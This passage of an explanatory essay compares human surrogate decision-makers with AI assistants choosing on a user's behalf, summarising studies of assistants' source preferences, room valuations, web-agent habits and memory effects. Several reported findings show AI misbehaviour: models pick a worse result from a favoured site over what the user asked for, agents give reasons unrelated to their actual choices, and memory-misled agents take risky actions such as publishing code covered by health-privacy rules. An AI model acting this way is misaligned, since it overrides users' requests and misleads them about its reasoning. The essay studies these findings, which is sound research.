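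His remedy, measuring expectations, seems to work at least in the laboratory. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) used a scoring rule to learn what players in a two-person game expected their opponents to do, and he thinks their experiment shows compellingly that such data can solve the problem. He is more cautious about research outside the laboratory. Even with honest reports of people's beliefs, researchers still have to make untestable assumptions about preferences.

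*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a belief can lead to the same choices as a preference. It models an official who has to choose a policy without knowing which one suits the situation. He gains 1 if he picks the right policy and nothing otherwise. He can investigate first, but learning more takes more effort. The paper proves that, however often the official chooses each policy, some starting belief would lead him to choose them that often. It also proves that a liking for particular policies has the same effect on his choices as a suitably biased starting belief.

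We can use Ilinov and colleagues' formulas to construct an example with two policies, L and R. One official starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right, but he enjoys choosing R, which is worth 23% as much to him as being right. Another has no favourite but starts out 62.5% sure that R is right. If investigating takes both the same moderate effort, each will choose R 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. An onlooker who recorded thousands of their decisions and knew the right answer each time would find no difference between them. Ilinov and colleagues conclude that an observer can't identify both beliefs and preferences from choice frequencies in this setting.

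The proof requires every right choice to be equally good and every wrong one equally bad. Ilinov and colleagues give an example with other payoffs in which a liking for certain actions can produce choices that no starting belief would produce. Unequal stakes might therefore help an onlooker tell such a liking from a starting belief. Stakes are often unequal in hospitals, where a daughter may think it far worse to refuse a ventilator her father wanted than to accept one he didn't. But the onlooker would have to know how bad she thought each mistake would be.

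Computer scientists face a related problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer someone's aims from their behaviour. They represent those aims as a numerical reward for each step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a result from Magnac and Thesmar (2002), that behaviour doesn't determine the rewards even if the onlooker knows what each action leads to and how much the person discounts the future. Imagine a traveller who pays a deposit on entering each town and gets it back with interest when she leaves. If the interest exactly makes up for the delay, the deposits shouldn't affect her route, whatever their size, so an onlooker who sees only her route can't tell whether she paid any.

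Extra information can fill the gap left by behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that recovers professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, which was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win. It also reports a proof that rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, from someone's behaviour in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. That result resembles the test of varying the principal, though work of this kind commonly assumes that the person knows the consequences.

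### Behaviour without any assumptions

All these results assume that people act sensibly on what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function (what she wants) and a *planner*, the process that turns those wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. An onlooker sees only the actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any set of actions is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the same actions whatever the person wants.

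Under the theorem, the daughter who refuses a ventilator for her father may want comfort care and be good at getting what she wants. She might equally want the ventilator and be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite, or she might want nothing and act from pure habit. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the onlooker knows what the person would do in every situation. The paid predictions and shuffled lists would give the onlooker more behaviour to explain, but each of these accounts could explain that too.

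Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the account in which she always does the opposite of what she wants by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour. Most people would reject that account as contrived, but if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, "she maximises X" and "she minimises the opposite of X" are about equally simple. They also argue that an account of a real person's wants and biases that we would find reasonable is more complicated than absurd ones, such as an account in which she wants only to do exactly what she does. A reasonable account has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

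The argument about complicated accounts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and defend mostly with qualitative reasons, is weaker than the argument about opposites. Human behaviour is complicated, and the simplest description of all of it might well be a creature with certain wants and biases. One could raise a similar difficulty in physics, where a theorist could always replace a law of nature with a list of everything that happens, and physicists have still found simplicity a useful guide. But simplicity alone seems unable to choose between opposites.

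People judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which cannot be derived from observation alone. For example, we assume that a daughter probably doesn't want her father to suffer, and that people who take trouble to do something usually meant to do it.

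### What shared assumptions can settle

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) shows how much an onlooker can infer with such assumptions. Its 24 short animations show a large figure and a small one moving around a maze that contains a flower and a tree. The small figure is trying to reach one of these. The large one may be trying to reach one too, or to help or hinder the small one, for example by pushing it along or blocking a doorway. The researchers stopped each animation at four points and asked 20 adults what each figure was trying to do.

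They compared the answers with those of a computer model that infers goals from actions. In the model, a figure trying to help or hinder another figure gets a reward equal to the other's expected reward multiplied by a weight, minus a penalty for its own movements. The weight is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. It resembles the weights in the assistants' scores, except that a hinderer actively wants the other to fail.

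The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.83. A rival model that relied on visual cues such as distance and speed did nearly as well, at 0.77. But on whether the large figure was helping or hindering, the correlation was 0.73 for the first model and only 0.44 for the rival. By the end of the full animations, the first model and the participants agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. So an onlooker who reasons about what a proxy believes and wants can tell from very little evidence whether the proxy is helping or hindering, and can judge this much as other people would.

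However, the experiment measured agreement between the model and people, which shows that they make similar assumptions but not whether those assumptions are true. In one animation, the small figure was almost at the flower when the large one pushed it a step closer and then went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model didn't at that point, because the small figure would probably have got there anyway and a helper didn't need to make the effort. Ullman and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent in their model helps only if the other has some chance of success, whereas people often help others towards goals they think are hopeless. An onlooker who shared the model's assumptions might misjudge a son who fights for a treatment that his mother wanted but that he expects to fail.

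If people are born with such assumptions, infants might show them. A 2007 study found that infants preferred puppets that helped others to puppets that hindered them, and *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) investigated whether 10-month-olds were responding to what the helper had in mind. The original preference has proved hard to reproduce. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the 2007 experiment using animated videos and detailed advice from its lead researcher, and 16 of the 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

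The maze's most doubtful assumption, when applied to real proxies, is that the large figure can accurately predict what the small one will do. The researchers also told participants that both figures knew the whole layout, including the position of every goal. An onlooker who assumed that Lena understood her employer's remark as well as Ruth understood hers would wrongly conclude that Lena had booked the train to please herself. If he allowed that she might have misunderstood, he would have to allow the same for Omar.

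## What AI assistants choose when users leave matters open

Suppose Priya asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room in Lisbon for under €150 a night, with free cancellation. The assistant finds two rooms that meet both conditions, one on Booking.com and one on Expedia, and books the one on Booking.com. Priya never said which site she prefers, so the assistant made that choice for her.

An onlooker could explain the booking in three ways. The assistant may have its own tendency to pick Booking.com, which does not imply feelings about the site. It may be acting on a belief about typical users, for example that most travellers like Booking.com. Or it may be treating the site's name as a sign of quality, because rooms listed there have usually turned out well.

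Researchers can give an AI assistant the same choice as often as they like, whereas they can't ask a daughter to decide about the same ventilator a thousand times. They can also hide or change the name of the site, or tell the assistant something new about Priya, and start again each time with an assistant that remembers none of the earlier trials.

### The developer's rule

An assistant's mandate comes partly from its user and partly from its developer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant, Claude. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that the document sets out what it means for Claude to be helpful while remaining safe and ethical, and gives advice on difficult trade-offs. Any other training or instruction that Anthropic gives Claude should be consistent with the constitution.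 OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, for its models.

The rules a human proxy must follow and her own inclinations usually have different origins. A daughter in Illinois can learn that the law requires her to follow her father's wishes and still dread ventilators as much as before. Anthropic, however, uses its constitution in training and expects the content to shape Claude's behaviour directly. If Claude tends towards one choice when its instructions run out, that tendency may come from the developer's rule. An observer would need to know what the rule requires before calling the tendency Claude's own.

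A general statement of values still can't settle every choice Priya left open, such as which of two hotel sites to use. Most of the experiments are about small choices like this.

### Favourite shops and websites

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each model searched the web, received up to ten results at a time, and picked those it judged suitable. They treated the website a result came from as its source.

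To compare sources fairly, the researchers needed results that served the user equally well. A separate language model, which was given no web addresses or source names, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. It agreed with human checkers about as closely as the checkers agreed with each other. The researchers then paired results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements. They ran every list repeatedly, with each result in every position, because a model may favour whatever comes first.

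A source that competes mostly against unpopular ones will look popular. To allow for this, Song and colleagues rated the sources much as chess federations rate players, taking the strength of the opposition into account. They then turned each source's rating, β, into a preference score:

score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

The average source has a β of 0 and a score of 0. ν (nu) reflects how often the model picks both or neither of two results. If ν is 2, for example, a β of 0.4 gives a score of 0.10, so the model picks results from that source 10 percentage points more often than results from the average source.

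Every model favoured some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Among the four most common sources in each domain, favoured sources had a median score of 15 points and avoided ones −18. The models mostly agreed with each other. All 12 favoured Walmart, and only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

Models often picked a worse result when it came from a source they favoured. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where a model picked just one of the two. Models typically picked the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better one came from an avoided source. They picked it 19% of the time when both sources were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse result came from the avoided source and the better one from the favoured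 source.

Some of this difference follows from the method, because the researchers classed a source as favoured if the model picked it often in these same runs. Still, the 68% means that the source usually outweighed something the user had asked for. Priya's assistant would be overriding her request in the same way if it booked a room without free cancellation on its favoured site when the other site had a room with it.

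To check whether favoured sources simply had better-written listings, the researchers hid web addresses and source names and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9 points. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of results that met the same requirements and swapped the sources shown without changing the titles or text. Every model picked a result more often when it carried the favoured source's label. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, from 9 to 21 points for academic papers and from 2.5 to 24 points for hotels, though for a few models the hotel difference could have been chance.

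The swap shows that the name itself affects the choice, whatever the listing contains, but not why. The assistant could favour the name, expect users to favour it, or take it as a sign of quality, and the result would be the same.

### How a sign of quality becomes a habit

Song and colleagues found some support for the idea that models prefer certain sources because they have learned to associate those names with better results. Sources whose results met users' requirements well tended to have higher preference scores.

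To test how this could happen, the researchers trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and rewarded them for picking whichever product met the request better. In one version, the name of one shop in each pair, such as Kelto, appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples. The researchers then offered the models pairs of products that met the request equally well. Averaged over three pairs of shops, the models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. They picked it 25% to 29% of the time when its name had appeared on the better product in only 20% of the training examples, and about half the time when the examples were balanced.

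Nobody rewarded these models specifically for choosing Kelto. They may have learned that Kelto's products are usually better, or simply learned to pick Kelto, and both would lead to the same choices between equally suitable products. A model that learned the first should rely less on the name once the listing shows what the product is like, because a shop's reputation, like a survey of what most patients want, is most useful to someone who knows nothing else. The 68% figure suggests that the models often give the name too much weight. One possible defense is that a listing never shows everything, and a well-known site may be better at refunds.

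When a user set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some models justified picking the favoured retailer's product by reasoning that the retailer usually offers low prices. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the same acceptable price to both listings, which should have removed the preference if it came only from expecting lower prices. The favoured retailer's share fell from 87.6% to 59.3% for Tulu-3-8B, but only from 96.4% to 93.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A belief about prices explains much of Tulu's preference and very little of Qwen's. The rest could come from a belief about something else, such as delivery, or from a disposition to favour the retailer.

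### Trusted names and neutral instructions

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences in 12 mostly small models. They showed the models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The question called for a judgement of quality, and because the stories had the same content, the models had almost nothing but the outlet's name to judge by.

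Some of the choices look like a sensible use of reputation, because they varied with the subject in a way that a fixed preference for a name would not. Models picked papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They picked the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

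Other results don't fit a coherent belief about quality. The models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its age was given in years or as a founding date. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its handle on X, which the model may not have recognised.

Khan and colleagues also used real news from AllSides, a website that puts left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to pick one of the three articles. The larger models mostly favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names among the articles, the choices shifted with the names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Someone who saw only which articles the models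 picked would have overestimated how much the politics of the text affected their choices. The swap can't show whether the models favoured these outlets for their perceived reliability, the politics associated with them, or their expected appeal to readers.

Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preference. Telling them what the user cared about worked much better. In a task where models chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. It picked the fastest seller 53.9% of the time without guidance and 69.3% when told to focus on speed.

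Song and colleagues saw the same contrast in their experiment with missing prices. Telling models that the web address had nothing to do with the price changed the favoured retailer's share by about one percentage point. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points. Priya will probably counter her assistant's defaults better by saying what she wants than by asking it to be impartial. Omar, the train-lover with a modest λ, also gave way to a clear order, but so would an assistant that had merely guessed wrongly about typical users.

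The Amazon task gives some evidence that the models don't share an accurate belief about typical shoppers. Without guidance, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price than other models did, and Mistral-Nemo gave more to sellers' ratings. If all the models were trying to choose as a typical shopper would, most of them were wrong about how typical shoppers choose.

### What a room is worth to an assistant

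An assistant's choice of one website over another shows which it prefers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of assistants' preferences in money. The researchers told a model that it was assisting a user who relied on it for every decision, and gave it 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in view, floor, price, cancellation terms and other features, and the model had to answer A or B. They gave it no other information about the user.

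The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature added to a room's appeal and how much a higher price reduced it. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the model's *willingness to pay*, the highest extra price at which the feature is still worth having.

For GPT-4o, the estimates were 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price, each for a change of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). One standard deviation is 0.5 for club access, because half the rooms had it, and about HK$566 for price. Club access therefore adds 3.72 ÷ 0.5 = 7.44 to a room's appeal, and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 3.12 ÷ 566 = 0.0055, so club access offsets a price increase of 7.44 ÷ 0.0055, or about HK$1,350. The table shows the results for three models, in Hong Kong dollars, next to estimates for people from an earlier study by Masiero and colleagues,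 which was also the source of the list of room features.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone to use | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

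All three models paid less than people for a view and much more for the club and for free cancellation. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale, not as the right answers. Still, if the models had relied on an accurate belief about typical guests, their figures should have been close to the human ones and to each other. But Llama's value for the smartphone was ten times Gemini's. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models didn't rely on such a belief, but they could still have had mistaken beliefs about guests or dispositions of their own.

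Wording also affected the values. The description of the club was longer than the others and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut it to mention only access, Llama's value fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They suggest that a hotel could exploit this by describing its features at length. That may be so, but the longer description also contained more information, and a person who learned that breakfast was included would also pay more. To separate the effect of length from that of information, the researchers would need to test a longer description that adds no information.

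Some of the choices didn't depend on what the rooms offered. Llama and Gemini both leaned towards room A, which always came first in the main run, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the rooms in reverse order. The researchers also excluded several smaller models from the analysis, partly because these models always picked the first room or seemed to prefer paying more.

### Telling the assistant about the user

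Reusens and colleagues then gave the models information about the user. Shown three earlier choices in which the user always took the more expensive room, the models raised their value for club access by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three earlier choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the values. A single choice had a less reliable effect. Shown one choice of a cheaper room, GPT-4o raised its values for every feature except the minibar.

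Descriptions of the user had even stronger effects. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, and the other two did in more than 95% of choices. Reusens and colleagues point out that real travellers on a budget may pay a little extra for comfort or for a booking they can cancel.

When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, in a hotel where the most expensive room cost HK$3,200. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the effect of price, so it grows without limit as that effect approaches zero. Gemini gave price little weight, which is reasonable when the user's company is paying. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini would have paid that much.

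These shifts show that the assistant's own disposition is not strong enough to override what it learns about the user. Its defaults when it knows nothing about a guest remain ambiguous, because they may reflect either its own disposition or a guess about guests in general.

### Discount badges and the shortest route

Assistants that use websites on their own can make more of the choices a user leaves open, because they also decide how long to search. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight-booking site and an estate agency. They gave four web agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car for a weekend. Some instructions mentioned one of the user's values or preferences, such as tradition or saving money, and others gave only the task.

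When given only the task, the agents tended towards frugality and conformity, choosing cheaper items and popular, highly rated ones. Both are reasonable guesses about what typical users want, and a high rating is a sign of quality, so neither tendency has to reflect the agents' own dispositions. The finding also rests on only 55 usable runs.

The agents may also have been trying to finish quickly. They often took the fewest steps they could, and discount and bestseller badges gave them a reason to stop searching. When the user had stated a value, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.86 on tasks without them. An agent that buys the first item with a discount label will look frugal, although it never compared prices.

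The agents' explanations are weak evidence too. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents sometimes cited the user's stated value and then followed an unrelated cue, such as mentioning concern for people and nature and then clicking on a discount. When nothing on the page matched the stated value, an agent might strain to connect a product to it, for example by arguing that organic milk was innovative.

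Defaults like these have larger effects when many people use the same assistant. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes work by Allouah and colleagues, who found that shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that updating the model can substantially shift products' market shares. If the users and products stay the same, a shift after an update must come from the model. The new version may have different dispositions or different beliefs about shoppers, but either way the agents' earlier purchases did not simply reflect what users wanted.

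### Treating an open question as settled

Someone choosing for another person can fill a gap in that person's stated preferences without noticing it. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B lists of people's preferences and asked questions about them. The lists settled only some of the questions, and a model answered the others correctly only if it recognised that they were open.

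Suppose Priya ranks wine above cheese, cheese above bread, and bread above olives. This ranking doesn't determine whether she would rather have wine and olives or cheese and bread, because she prefers wine to both cheese and bread but likes olives less than either. In comparisons like this, all four models almost always chose the basket with the single best item, even when it held one item and the other held 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

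Accuracy on open questions was far lower than on settled ones, and close to zero in several settings. It was lowest where the models had to work out that no answer followed, and higher where an item was missing from the list. Counting answers as correct when the models stated their assumptions barely changed the gap. When the models could write and run programs, they built their assumptions into the code, and their answers to questions like the one about baskets were always wrong.

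Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped on some tasks. When the list gave only some of a person's comparisons, this option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise which questions the list left open, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it even when the list settled the question. Telling models not to make assumptions didn't reliably solve the problem either.

These were formal exercises in which the models weren't buying anything for anyone. Reputation can't explain their choices, since there was no shop or brand to go by. The models may have assumed that people typically care most about getting their favourite item, or they may have applied a familiar rule without any view about people.

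The result complicates the test of watching what a proxy chooses when the principal has no known preference, because the test works only if the proxy realises that the matter is open. A model may wrongly treat the user's preferences as settled. If it is nearly certain that Priya wants the wine and the olives, it will choose them whatever it favours itself, unless it gives its own disposition more than half the weight. An observer who took this as a sign of the model's own taste would be wrong, because the choice came from a mistaken belief about Priya.

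### Memories applied in the wrong place

Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations. These facts can help them make choices the user hasn't specified, but assistants can also apply them where they aren't relevant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied assistants that have to choose the settings of the software tools they run for professional tasks. In one scenario, the user wants to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The assistant remembers that the user likes to skim novels, and runs a "quick" check of the data where a "comprehensive" one was appropriate.

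Dabas and colleagues built 105 scenarios of this kind in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each model completed every task with no memories of the user, with neutral memories, and with memories showing a trait such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. The researchers counted how many of the important settings moved from the value chosen without memories towards a worse one. Across the eight models, 5% to 12% of these settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% with memories of a trait.

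This comparison separates explanations that the other studies do not. The same model chose the better setting on the same task when it knew nothing about the user, so neither its own default nor its beliefs about typical users can explain the change. Neutral memories had little effect, so the mere presence of memories can't explain it either. The setting changed because of the assistant's picture of this particular user. The assistant had apparently applied the user's impatience to a task that called for care, though someone who saw only the careless setting might call the assistant itself careless.

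The percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Dabas and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios and revise them over several rounds to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words, such as "quick", with the settings. To test how much this tailoring mattered, the researchers gave each task memories written for a different task about the same trait, with no shared terms. With these memories, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

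A similar effect can occur with real tools. The researchers scanned the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 whose settings looked vulnerable. When they put 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools through the same process, the effect appeared in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a software project public even though its code fell under US health-privacy rules.

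Dabas and colleagues judge the settings by what the task requires, which isn't always what the user would have chosen. Someone who hates waiting might have picked the quick check and regretted it later. An assistant that picks it for her could be following substituted judgment correctly and failing only by the best-interests standard. The researchers didn't ask users what they would have chosen, so the study can't show how often the assistant guessed right. This objection is weaker where the assistant's memory contains little about the user's work, since many people who skim novels are careful with data.

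The way assistants store memories may make the problem worse. Dabas and colleagues tested three widely used memory systems and found that they often stored a user's preference as a general instruction, without the context in which the user had expressed it. A remark about cheap holidays could then reach the assistant as a rule about money. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

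A filter that removes irrelevant memories before the assistant sees them worked perfectly on the 105 scenarios, where the researchers had kept personal life and work strictly separate. They then tested it on 50 cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, some of which were hard to tell apart. In one case, a user wanted help planning meals, and the relevant memory was that she followed the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which suggests that she is a vegetarian. The filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. An assistant relying on it would often have lacked the facts it needed to fill a gap as the user would have wished.

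## Telling an assistant's dispositions from its model of the user

A daughter who decides about her father's ventilator also makes choices for herself, and those choices show what she values when she isn't acting for him. Priya's assistant books hotel rooms for her but never for itself, so an observer can't make the same comparison. He needs to know what the assistant's own disposition could be before he can ask whether a booking came from that disposition or from its model of Priya.

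Some researchers think a language model has fairly stable preferences of its own, while others think the preferences belong to a character the model is playing. Sceptics think the reported preferences depend mostly on how researchers asked about them.

### Preferences of the model itself

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models have coherent values. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to choose the state of the world it would prefer, answering only A or B. The researchers swapped the order of the options, repeated the questions and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

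They then looked for numbers that would reproduce these results. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and the model should pick *x* over *y* with this probability:

chance of picking *x* = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If the parrot has an average utility of 2, another outcome has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time.

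The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, circular preferences, which fit no ranking, fell below 1% of the triples tested. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

In one disturbing result, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve of the form *a* × ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. Because the curve is logarithmic, modest differences in utility produce large exchange rates. If two countries' curves have the same *a*, a utility gap between them as large as the gap between saving one life and saving ten in the same country gives an exchange rate of ten to one.

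Consistency alone doesn't show that the values are the model's own, since a proxy who follows her principal's consistent preferences also chooses consistently. The questions didn't ask the models to choose on anyone's behalf, but a model that answered as it expected most people to could have been just as consistent. Larger models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from overlapping data. That data could have given the models shared values or a shared picture of what people value. The exchange rates are harder to explain as guesses about how typical people would answer, since few people would openly value one Japanese life at ten American ones.

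A ranking might also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated the utilities of seven models, then gave them writing and translation tasks and told them that an outcome they ranked high or low would follow. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake found no reliable difference in the quality of the work. A person who is already doing her best might not write a better essay for a reward she wants, either. But the result means an onlooker can't assume that a ranking from forced choices will affect how hard an assistant works for Priya.

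### The effect of the setting

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models' judgements depend on the order of the options, the wording and the method of asking, and that their pairwise preferences can be circular. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in models' answers about what items are worth, but doesn't conclude that the answers are useless. The paper adds that even a model whose answers fit a single set of dollar values may value items differently from the person it is answering for.

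Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's choices depend on the task it is doing, which earlier checks had mostly left out. They asked five models to choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as "better vibes" and life expectancy, and in another they compared 50 outcomes of the kinds Mazeika and colleagues had used.

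For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly changed the country rankings in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the question did so in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5%. Rewording mattered much less than changing the task, so this model's preferences were not simply artefacts of wording.

The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, in two when it was writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

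Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the typical pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Such ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs shifted by a factor of 20 or more. This affects the typical figure less, and the monetary value of a human life still varied by a factor of nearly two.

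These results are evidence against a fixed scale of values that a model applies everywhere. They don't show that the model has no preferences, because someone who chooses faithfully for others should also choose differently in different settings. A ghostwriter who picks one country for a student's essay and another for a comedian's video may be thinking of what each client would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects.

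### Preferences of a character

Developers train a language model to write as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it play other characters, or *personas*. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different personas share any internal mechanisms for preferring one thing to another.

They first showed two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and asked which one the models would complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

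The researchers then trained a *linear probe* to predict a task's utility from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. On tasks not used in training, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It did better than a similar formula applied to a separate program's description of the text, so it was probably detecting more than the subject of the task.

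The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. Telling the model that it adored cheese raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and across many such prompts the changes in score correlated with the changes in choice at about 0.95. Telling Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty, reversed the probe's usual order, so that harmful responses scored above harmless ones.

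The researchers had trained this probe only on the default assistant. The cruel character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the cruel character's preferences. That correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one. The probe seems to have found something the two characters share, perhaps a common way of marking a task as attractive, which each character applies to different tasks.

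To test whether the probe had found a cause of the choices, Gilg and colleagues changed the activations while the model ran, a method called *steering*. They added the probe's weights, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activations for one task and subtracted them from those for the other. In Gemma, the chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they boosted. Steering with a random list of numbers had no effect. Steering with the assistant's probe also worked on six other personas, where the chance ranged from about 5% to 95% on average.

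The sharing between personas had limits. Each probe's predictions were biased towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. When the researchers trained a cruel character into Qwen instead of describing it in a prompt, the assistant's probe could not predict that character's preferences (correlation −0.10). They also found no sign that all the personas' preferences tended towards those of a single underlying character.

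If preferences belong to personas, an assistant's own disposition is that of the character its developer trained it to play by default. Priya can change that character by telling her assistant to act like a thrifty travel agent. Because she chose the new disposition, what the assistant favours would then differ less from what it thinks she wants. The experiments don't separate the two either. Some prompts set one of the character's likings against another, such as cheese against maths, but none set a liking against the wishes of a user the character was serving.

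### Running the human tests on software

An observer can use the tests for human proxies on an assistant, and some of them work better there. The observer can vary the evidence about the user as finely as they like, and can try to set the assistant's starting belief by telling it that half of all users prefer each of two booking sites and that nothing is known about this user. An observer usually can't set a person's starting belief.

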